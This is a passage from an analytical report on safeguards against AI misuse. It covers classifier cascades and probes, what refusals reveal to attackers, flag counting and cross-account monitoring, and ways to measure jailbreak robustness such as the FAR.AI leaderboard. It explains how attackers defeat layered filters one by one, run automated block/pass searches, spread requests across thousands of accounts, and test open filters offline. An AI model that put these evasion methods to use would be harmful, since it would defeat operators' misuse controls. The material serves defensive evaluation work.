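If the probe gives a logit of 3 (95%) and the classifier gives −2 (12%), the combined logit is 0.75 (68%), so the probe's high score outweighs the classifier's low one. But if an attacker pushes the classifier's logit down to −6, the combined probability falls to 26%, even though the probe's logit is unchanged. A rule that lets either classifier block would avoid this weakness but raise more false alarms.

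The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute, relative to the first | Refusals in live traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
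| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
| Production system | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

The saving in compute is large and not in doubt. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.

The company also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. However, the researchers' rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before they added the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe. The production system refuses about a third less than that rebuilt version, but slightly more than either of the two intermediate systems.

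### Is the new system more robust?

The apparent steady improvement in the last column is based on very few findings. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the oldest system, 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, 5 in 569,000 against the cascade and 1 in 198,000 against the production system.

Suppose the production system were no better than the oldest one. Each of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems would then have had a 22% chance of turning up in the production system, because it received 22% of their combined queries. The chance of at most one landing there is

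$$0.778^{14} + 14 \times 0.222 \times 0.778^{13} \approx 0.15$$

A result this good would occur by chance in about one comparison out of seven. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the exchange classifier and 0.11 for the cascade. None of these is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing the cascade with the production system gives a probability of about 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference.

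The evidence for the exchange design as a whole is somewhat stronger. All three newer systems use it, and together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which gives a probability of about 0.045. But this pooling wasn't planned in advance, and it combines three quite different systems.

The calculation also assumes that queries are independent, which they aren't. One skilled participant may send thousands of related queries and report several vulnerabilities, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of participants than the number of queries, and all of these probabilities are too low.

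The tests also differed in which model the classifiers guarded. The oldest system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Opus 4, and the production system guarded Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the earlier work had found that the classifiers largely determine how robust the whole system is.

For the cascade and the production system, they also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the bounty terms. Participants received practice questions with scoring lists, which should have made attacks easier to find. Participants could also earn more for universal jailbreaks but less for partial ones, which may have discouraged reports of attacks that worked on only six or seven questions. These changes could have raised or lowered the count.

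The January 2026 claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak of the production system depends on a strict definition, under which an attack must get answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. A footnote in the same paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions, and the one high-risk vulnerability meets that definition.

No participant in the bounty programme had found a single jailbreak of the two-stage cascade that answered all the questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But according to another footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result therefore shows what participants managed in the time they gave it, and doesn't rule out success by a more determined adversary. The same caution applies to the production system.

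### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google has also reached similar conclusions about cost but is more cautious about robustness. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since put such probes into its Gemini products. These probes examine only the request, not the reply.

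The researchers' main difficulty was that they trained their probes on short requests, but users can send up to a million tokens. A probe that averages its score over all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage almost to nothing, and it missed 99% of attacks in very long requests. Taking the highest score anywhere in the request solves this but causes many more false alarms. One such probe missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long requests. The researchers chose a probe that averages over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and takes the highest average, which missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long requests.

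They compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to act as a classifier. The table shows the share of attacks that each missed.

| Type of attack | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long requests | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Several messages | 26% | 14% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New attacks written by a language model | 42% | 21% |

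The probe and the language model are equally good on short requests. On other types, sometimes the probe and sometimes the language model has at least about twice the other's miss rate, which makes them worth combining. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade that passes a request if the probe's score is very low, blocks it if the score is very high, and otherwise sends it to the language model. A cascade that sent about 8% of requests to the language model had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every request. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the ranking is tentative.

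The overall error is also a poor measure of performance against adversaries, because the researchers gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a miss. Attacks are so rare that this weighting is sensible for an operator with millions of honest users, and it explains how the chosen probe could have an overall error of 2.6% while missing 42% of the newly written attacks. The cascade can't correct a miss when the probe is confident, because the language model then never reads the request. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

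*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker who can tell which layer blocked an attempt can defeat a layered pipeline one layer at a time. If two independent filters each miss 5% of attacks, an attacker needs about 400 attempts on average to get past both by chance. An attacker who can work on each filter separately needs about 20 attempts per filter, or 40 in all.

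## What a refusal reveals and how repeated probing is detected

An attacker who wants to work on one filter at a time has to find out which filter blocked each attempt, and refusals often reveal this. But the operator can record the requests it refuses and look for people who keep trying.

### What a refusal tells the user

A refusal shows that something blocked the exchange, and its timing suggests what. If the refusal comes before any of the reply, a filter probably blocked the request. If the reply breaks off halfway, a streaming classifier probably stopped it. For example, if a bakery's chatbot breaks off just after naming a flour, a rival baker can guess which detail triggered the classifier.

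The format of a refusal can show which component produced it. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* describes three formats. When the streaming classifier intervenes, the reply ends with a refusal code, a policy category such as cybersecurity, and a short explanation. A request that fails the input checks returns an error, and a model that declines by itself writes an ordinary reply. Microsoft names the category of harm in its Azure error messages, for both requests and replies.

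A delayed reply also gives an attacker information. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company may withhold a reply from a suspicious user while it runs further checks. If the reply then appears, the user knows that the first check found something and the later ones did not, so an attacker can detect a third result between a pass and a block.

Some of these details help attackers more than others. Someone who asks about chemical weapons and reads that the request was refused for chemistry learns almost nothing beyond the refusal. The category is most informative when it is surprising, which is often when the filter is wrong. A nurse who asks about a drug dose and is refused for cybersecurity can see that the filter made a mistake. Knowing which component caused the refusal helps an attacker much more, because the attacker can then defeat the filters one by one.

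### What it costs to reveal less

Even if an operator used the same message for every refusal, an attacker could still tell from the timing whether a request was blocked or a reply was interrupted, unless the operator also withheld each reply until all checks had finished. Operators use streaming classifiers to avoid that delay.

Randomly reversing some verdicts would add false positives and misses, and it protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can submit the same text several times and take the majority verdict. If the filter reverses 10% of its verdicts, the majority of five matches its original verdict more than 99% of the time. The operator could make the random choice once per text, so that resubmitting gave the same answer, but an attacker could get a new draw by changing the text slightly.

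Rate limits slow down an attacker who uses a single account. At 1,000 requests a day, a search of a million requests takes nearly three years on one account but a day on 1,000 accounts. A low limit also hurts honest customers with heavy traffic, such as companies that run their own products on the model.

Identity checks make additional accounts harder to obtain. Two versions of Anthropic's help page in *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* show that the company was rolling out identity verification for a few uses in spring 2026. The checks burden honest users, who have to hand over personal documents, and people who have no suitable documents.

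### Whether refusals should give reasons

The main argument for opaque refusals is that any explanation reaches both attackers and honest users, because the operator cannot yet tell them apart when it sends a refusal. Attackers get more use out of the explanation because they make many more attempts.

Honest users need the explanation to correct a request, contest a block or switch to another tool. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a customer who believes that its filters have repeatedly blocked a legitimate request should send the exact safety message, the time and the model. Someone who never learned that a filter had acted could not send these details. Refusals also need to be clear to software, because a program that mistakes one for a technical fault may resend the same request repeatedly, making an honest customer look like an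 attacker.

Anthropic's secret restriction on AI research with Claude Fable 5 hid more than an opaque refusal does, because users couldn't tell that a safeguard had acted. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company had disclosed the restriction only in a 319-page safety document. When it ended the secrecy, it also promised developers a reason for each refusal and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". The episode shows that hidden interventions damage trust in a company, but not whether they would have slowed attackers.

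Secrecy is also weak security by an old principle in cryptography, which is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Users can replace a key quickly, but not a whole system. A harm classifier can't fully meet this standard because someone who knows all its mistakes can exploit them, so its operator has good reason to keep the weights private. But an attacker can learn about those mistakes from the classifier's verdicts alone, and replacing the classifier after they leak means retraining it. Operators should therefore assume in their tests that attackers know the design.

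Naming the category and offering an appeal seems worth the small amount of information it gives away. The case for withholding scores and the identity of the component that refused is stronger, since honest users rarely need either. Developers are a partial exception, because their programs have to handle a filter's refusal differently from a technical error.

### What a verdict gives away when nobody is watching

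In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. The attack's only feedback was whether the classifier blocked each input, and it ran on accounts exempt from bans. The institute thinks better classifiers alone may not be enough against such attacks, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across traffic. It reports that both companies have developed specific countermeasures and are testing their defences with its help.

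The exemption from bans limits what the result shows. The institute notes that repeated flags on a standard account would probably lead to a ban, so how hard such an attack is in practice depends on how many flags it draws and how the operator responds.

### Counting flags

Cross-request monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many requests or accounts. The simplest version stores every flag with its account, time and severity, and reviews an account once it has enough flags.

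Microsoft scores a customer's pattern of use by how often its classifiers find harmful content, how severe the content is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts, for example, suggest intent. A language model may then check a sample of the flagged text, and an employee may examine it if the automated result is too uncertain. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

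OpenAI warns an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests, and cuts off its access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days after the warning. The delay gives an honest company time to find the customer responsible, but it also lets an attacker keep sending requests until the deadline. Companies can label requests with an identifier for each of their users, so that OpenAI can block one user instead of the whole company. A user blocked by mistake stays blocked, however, because OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an identifier. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes milder rules for cybersecurity, under which suspensions are temporary and customers who need access back before seven days have passed can appeal.

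Suppose a search draws 100,000 flags and the operator bans each account at its 20th flag. The attacker then needs

$$\frac{100{,}000}{20} = 5{,}000$$

accounts, which would cost \$10,000 at \$2 each or \$100,000 at \$20 each. A lower threshold makes the attack more expensive but bans more honest users.

Suppose the service has 10 million honest users, who each send 1,000 requests while the operator is counting flags. The filter wrongly flags 0.05% of requests from 9.9 million ordinary users, an average of half a flag each. The other 100,000 are specialists in sensitive fields, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of their requests, an average of ten each. If the errors are independent, the number of flags per user follows a Poisson distribution.

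| Ban at | Accounts the attacker needs | Ordinary users wrongly banned | Specialists wrongly banned | Share of banned accounts that are the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 flags | 20,000 | 1,700 | 97,000 | 17% |
| 10 flags | 10,000 | 0 | 54,000 | 16% |
| 20 flags | 5,000 | 0 | 350 | 94% |
| 40 flags | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A threshold of 20 flags looks like a good compromise if the filter wrongly flags 1% of the specialists' requests. At 2%, the same threshold would ban about 53,000 specialists instead of 350. To get back to roughly 350, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 34 flags, and the attacker would then need only about 2,900 accounts. Reducing false positives in sensitive fields therefore also makes stricter bans possible. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a specialist may work for weeks on one project that the filter keeps flagging, so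 high thresholds would cause more wrongful bans than the table shows.

The rate of wrongful bans is hard to establish. Anthropic (2025) banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans, which is about 3% of the appeals and 0.15% of the bans. If the reviewers were right to overturn those bans, at least 0.15% of all bans were wrongful. The true rate may be higher, because some honest users may not have appealed and the reviewers may have rejected other valid appeals.

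Needing thousands of accounts may not deter a well-funded attacker either. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites an Anthropic report of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts used to copy the abilities of Anthropic's models. That is more than the attacker in the table needs even at the strictest threshold.

### Comparing requests with one another

A count of flags leaves out every request that the filter passes. In a well-chosen search, a flag and a pass are about equally likely on each attempt, so the count misses about half of all attempts. An operator can also look for requests that resemble one another, because a search usually tries many versions of the same text.

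Researchers first developed this kind of monitoring for image classifiers, where an attacker tries to find a barely altered picture that the classifier mislabels. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, kept a history for each account. A neural network $E$ turned every submitted image into a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for similar images. For each new image $x$, the detector found the $k$ most similar images in the account's history, $x_1, \dots, x_k$, and computed the average distance to them:

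$$d(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert E(x) - E(x_i) \rVert$$

If the distance fell below a threshold, the detector reported an attack and the operator could close the account. Chen and colleagues used $k = 50$ and set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

Two standard attacks triggered averages of 288 and 6,377 detections before they succeeded, and would have needed about that many accounts. Both triggered one detection for every 51 images, nearly the fastest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier images for comparison. Chen and colleagues then adapted the attacks to the detector, and their most effective version still needed about 97 accounts to alter one image successfully. Storage cost at most $0.14 a month for a user who constantly sent images at the maximum rate.

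The timing of a ban can reveal how the detector measures similarity. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker who wanted to learn as much as possible per image would get about 5.6 bits from each banned account. If the operator delays each ban until the number of images reaches the next power of two, the ban can reveal at most 4.4 bits for accounts with up to about a million images. But the delay may let an attacker send twice as many images per account and so need only half as many accounts. Shorter delays would let attackers send at most 10% more images, but would raise the limit to 6.7 bits. An attacker maximizing information per image would get only 5.6 bits anyway, so the higher limit would restrict only an attacker willing to send many more images from each account.

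*Blacklight* (2020) criticised the earlier detector for catching only a small proportion of the queries in an attack. The history of a single account also doesn't show that an attacker is using several, so Blacklight compares each image with those from all accounts and rejects it if it is too similar. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), this type of defence had cut the success rate of leading attacks to as little as 0%.

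Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found that four stateful detectors, including Blacklight, failed against adaptive adversaries because their rejections and bans leaked information about how they worked. An operator who monitors chatbot traffic should expect attackers to study the monitor as well as the filter. This favours delayed responses, such as a later review of the account, over immediate rejections that show exactly which request looked too similar.

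Similar requests can also be innocent. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of successive stills from a security camera. A student who revises an essay twenty times with a chatbot would produce the same pattern.

### Misuse spread over many accounts

A rival can ask for the bakery's twelve secret details in twelve separate conversations without repeating any text, and each request may look harmless. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested this kind of misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and found that a monitor that looked across many conversations helped but still often missed the misuse.

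*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works as requests arrive. An ordinary classifier first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The monitor then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and places it in the group of earlier requests it resembles most, or starts a new group if none is close enough. Each group stores its suspicious requests from all accounts, without duplicates.

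A language model reviews the evidence when a new request has a high score, or when the group contains enough suspicious requests and the sum of its highest scores exceeds a threshold. Suppose each of the rival's twelve requests scores 0.3, too low for the bakery's filter to block, and the monitor triggers a review when the five highest scores in a group add up to more than 1.2. The fifth request brings the total to 1.5, so the review starts after the rival has asked for five details instead of all twelve.

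Brown and colleagues hid cyberattacks among ordinary conversations, with each attack using several accounts. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false alarm rate. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor, so most users would not notice the extra work.

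The improvement is modest, and the false alarms would be a serious problem in live traffic. In a test with 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false alarm rate of 1.47% means that about 400 harmless conversations are flagged, which is more than the number of harmful ones. If only one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, there would be about 147 false alarms for each harmful conversation. Refusing every flagged conversation would therefore be too drastic, but the same signal could help an operator decide which accounts to examine first.

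Six red-teamers then attacked the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and groups. They made over 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. Early versions sometimes put related requests into separate groups, which delayed the review, or kept ambiguous requests so long that they caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, although they had not designed it to do so. Attackers tended to reuse variants of a jailbreak after switching accounts, so the monitor processed several versions together. This is encouraging for defence against automated searches, which also produce many variants. Brown and colleagues acknowledge, however, that attackers can still hide evidence if they work hard to disguise their requests.

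### When honest users look like a campaign

Khilar studied the hardest case, in which the operator has only the accounts' requests and can't link accounts by payment or network data. He tested monitors on about a million real chat messages, mixed with campaigns by 50 accounts trying to copy a model's abilities. Monitors that examined each account separately caught almost none of the campaigns. On later data, a monitor that looked for groups of accounts moving in the same direction caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

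Honest users also form groups, for example when a class of students has the same homework. A campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive honest group that week. Suppose an honest group that looks exactly like the campaign appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks. If the operator accepts false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$ of weeks, the chance of catching the campaign in any week is at most

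$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

With $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\pi = 10\%$, the monitor can catch at most one campaign in ten, however good its algorithm. In Khilar's data, honest groups of accounts testing a model on standard mathematics questions triggered one monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as real campaigns did.

If the campaign differs even slightly from honest traffic, the operator can detect it by waiting. The best possible test needs on average about

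$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

weeks, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the monitor's weekly scores with and without the campaign. For $\alpha = 1\%$ and $D = 0.5$, that is about nine weeks. An attacker who imitates honest users well enough to halve $D$ doubles the wait. The formula assumes that weekly scores are independent and that the campaign continues, so it offers little protection against an attacker who needs only a short time.

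The good results also came from small groups of users. The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts observed, but they would be only 0.05% of 100,000 accounts. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that both kept false alarms low and caught most campaigns. Results were much better when other evidence had already exposed some of the accounts. When given 30% of a campaign's accounts, the monitor found 96% to 100% of them, although this test assumed that the operator knew the campaign's size. Payment and network records are therefore useful even if they identify only part of a campaign.

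### Missing records and offline searches

A monitor can compare requests only while the operator keeps them. Microsoft stores prompts and replies on its Azure service for up to 30 days to detect abuse, as its employee Singh (2025) explained to a customer in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*. Some customers with confidential data can opt out of storage and human review, but Microsoft warns that this may make abuse detection less accurate. OpenAI retains no data for some customers and compensates by also blocking individual suspicious requests. Blocking a request gives an immediate verdict, which a slower review would avoid.

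Operators can reduce the loss of privacy by storing flag counts, or lists of numbers like those Chen and colleagues used, instead of the full text. But a person can't judge from a list of numbers whether an account deserves a ban. Monitoring across accounts also makes appeals harder. If the monitor refuses a request because it resembles other customers' requests, the operator can't fully explain the decision without disclosing what those customers wrote.

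An attacker who searches offline leaves no records. Anyone who downloads an open-weight filter can test texts on their own computer as often as they like, without flags, rate limits or bans. Chen and colleagues stressed that their detector could not catch offline searches. Gao's gradient search against a public judge was one example.

Suppose a private filter shares enough mistakes with an open one that each text that passes the open filter has an independent 10% chance of passing the private one. An attacker with a single account would have an 88% chance of getting a text through before the 20th flag, while the search in the earlier example needed 5,000 accounts. Stricter monitoring would do little to prevent this, because the attacker sends so few requests. The operator can make it less likely by training the private filter to share fewer mistakes with the filters anyone can download.

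## Measuring a safeguard against an adversary who adapts

An operator who combines filters, monitoring and bans still needs to know how much protection they give. The easiest test is to replay known jailbreaks and measure the attack success rate (ASR). MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, measures how often a system's replies are acceptable, with and without publicly known attacks, and calls the difference the "resilience gap". If 95% of replies are acceptable normally and 80% under attack, the gap is 15 percentage points.

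A small gap may only mean that the developer has trained its filters on those attacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues wrote their own versions of public techniques because they expected companies to have blocked the widely shared originals. An adaptive adversary can also study the defence before choosing an attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues retested published defences with adaptive attacks and got past most of them, although many had shown an ASR near zero in their original tests.

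### Running an adaptive test

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could test its safeguards against people who revise their attacks. The developer gives testers at least the information and resources that the attackers of concern would have, and pays them for getting past the safeguards. Testers work through a set of harmful requests in any order, and the developer plots how many each tester has fulfilled against the time spent. Testing continues after launch, because a released system has far more users than testers and some of those users will share what they find.

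Bans are hard to test because a banned tester produces no data. Clymer and colleagues would leave testers' accounts open and add the delay each ban would have caused to the tester's total time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes two days and a tester would have lost five accounts, the tester's total rises by ten days.

The developer should not train the filters on the testers' attacks, except through routine patching that would also happen in deployment. Otherwise the filters may overfit to these particular testers' habits, as a statistical model can overfit to a reused test set.

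### Hours, queries, money and severity

When testers can keep revising their attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on when they stop. Evaluators therefore also report how much effort a successful attack took, or how useful it would be to an attacker.

| Measure | How evaluators obtain it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to the first universal jailbreak | Record the testers' working time until one strategy succeeds on most requests in a domain | The testers' skill, the time they spent building tools earlier, and how cheaply others can copy the result |
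| Vulnerabilities per query | Divide the number of distinct weaknesses found by the number of queries | How much thought went into each query, and how many people sent them |
| Money spent | Add up the costs of the search | Labour, tools and banned accounts, if evaluators count only the charges for using the model |
| Severity | Rate the help that the jailbreak yields | How hard the jailbreak was to find, unless evaluators rate that separately |

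In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from when GPT-5 was still new, Davies reports that the working time testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The testers still broke every model. Davies attributes the increase to investment in safeguards. Models' general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance.

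Seven hours of an expert's time is still less than one working day, and someone who gets the finished jailbreak from the expert doesn't have to spend that time. A novice working alone might take much longer or never succeed. The trend shows that safeguards can improve quickly, but not how long they would delay a particular attacker.

The number of vulnerabilities per query adjusts for the size of the search, but it can be based on very few vulnerabilities, as it was for Constitutional Classifiers++. Results are easier to compare when evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the startup Gray Swan reports how often prompt injection succeeds within 15 attacks. The rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against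 chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a test with one attempt per request can't detect.

### What finding nothing proves

Suppose testers make $n$ independent attempts and every one fails. If each attempt had a probability $p$ of success, the chance of this result was $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

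If 1,000 attempts all fail, the testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.3%. But at a rate of 0.3%, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, so testers who find nothing in one search can't rule out that they would probably find something in a second search of the same size.

The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 1,000 attempts are ten close variations on each of 100 ideas, the effective $n$ may be nearer 100, and the bound nearer 3%. The bound applies only to the kinds of attempts the testers made, so it doesn't limit the success rate of a method they left out. If the judge recognises only a share $r$ of the successes, the bound rises to $3/(rn)$.

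### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a comparison of safeguards that uses this bound. Timm and colleagues drew up 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one domain.

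Running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much. Each attack first ran on eight requests per domain, and ran on 24 others only if it succeeded on at least half. Attacks that again succeeded on at least half then ran on all 72 requests in that domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak in the random search |
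|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be due to chance. The expert also made a large difference against Grok 4.5, where 6.3% of random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. An upper bound on the success rate of random attacks is therefore weak evidence of what a skilled person could achieve.

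The first two costs are averages, which the researchers calculated by dividing their spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The whole random search cost roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. These sums cover only the charges for using the models, and they apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The $58 average covers attacks that worked in at least one domain, and the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the result when it claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain.

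Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first success, correcting for near-duplicate attacks. The estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok in the four domains where the random search had succeeded, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Grok was still cheaper to attack than Gemini, but the ranking of the domains changed. Cybersecurity was Grok's cheapest domain in the announcement, at $24, and the most expensive of the four in this second calculation, at $206. Such dollar figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

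The $14,200 in the last two figures is a calculated cost, not an amount anyone spent. After testing $n$ attacks and finding none that worked, the researchers assumed the highest success rate compatible with that result, $3/n$. At that rate, one success takes $n/3$ attacks on average, so they calculated the cost of testing that many. The figure would have been higher if they had tested more attacks and still found none that worked.

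They say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. That is too strong, because $14,200 is an average and some attackers will succeed for less. If the true success rate were at the upper bound, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding before spending that much.

The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. A success rate of 0.3% would mean roughly 300,000 universal jailbreaks among them, and the random search alone could not rule that out.

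### Why the leaderboard is a floor

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because running them at this scale would have cost too much, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. The leaderboard is therefore a broad test with fixed attacks, and a model that passes has met a minimum standard. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". But the test counted only universal jailbreaks, so an attack that worked on half the requests in a domain would not have appeared in the results.

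Less than a week later, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reported a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave is the chief executive of FAR.AI. The leaderboard's result was still correct for the attacks tested but would have misled anyone who took it as a general statement about the model.

The results also depend on how the researchers judged success. They used two LLM judges, one for compliance and one for relevance, and a rubric grader, all running on the same small model, GPT-5.4-mini. A reply counted as a success only if it passed all three, so a successful reply would be missed if any one of them wrongly rejected it.

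FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 replies to check this system. The system wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones, giving it a precision of about 96% and a recall of about 76% on this sample.

The misses matter more than they seem to because an attack has to reach a 75% threshold. The formula that corrects a reported rate for both kinds of error implies that an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the system missed a third of the harmful replies, so even an attack that worked every time would score only about 67% on average. Measurement error may therefore partly explain why no universal jailbreaks were found in biology. It can't be the whole explanation, because ten expert-guided attacks did reach the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3, so the system must recognise harmful replies more reliably for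 some attacks than for others.

The check has two weaknesses. The labelled sample included replies from only one of the four models in the final comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the rest came from earlier models. The reviewers also re-examined only the 84 replies on which the person and the automated system had disagreed. They did not see the earlier verdicts, but reviewing only disagreements can't find replies that both had judged wrongly, and it can only raise the measured agreement, which went from 86% to 89%.

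The red-teamers were not experts in the five domains and did not check whether the answers were correct. Timm and colleagues cite newer research finding that the loss of accuracy under a jailbreak disappears as models become more capable, so they don't expect wrong answers to protect anyone.

### Rating a single jailbreak

The leaderboard counts jailbreaks but does not measure how much an attacker gains from each. The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework addresses this for cybersecurity. It was published in November 2026 and is open for comment until 21 December. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari in *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the framework's four scores, each from 0 to 3.

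| | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools | The model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one specific action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can automate a task with little effort |
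| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, because it sets a lower and an upper limit on the effect of the other scores. A jailbreak that anyone can find and use matters little in this framework if it offers only what criminals can already buy. The Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and advises against relying on the system while it is a draft.

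Measuring how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools makes sense for someone deciding which weakness to fix first, but those tools include other companies' models. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and each model has a jailbreak that yields the same help. Each company could rate its own jailbreak zero because the other's model already provides that help, and neither would have a reason to fix its jailbreak quickly. A jailbreak's rating can also fall because a competitor has released a capable model with weak safeguards. Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale in July 2026, and Tom's Hardware notes that its baseline also moves.

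### From measurements to a claim about risk

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to connect such measurements to the harm it wants to prevent. One way to do this is with a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a British defence standard in defining this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. If the model lacks dangerous abilities, the company can base its argument on that alone. Otherwise, it has to rely on safeguards.

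The example that Clymer and colleagues work out is of the second kind. Somewhat simplified, it runs as follows:

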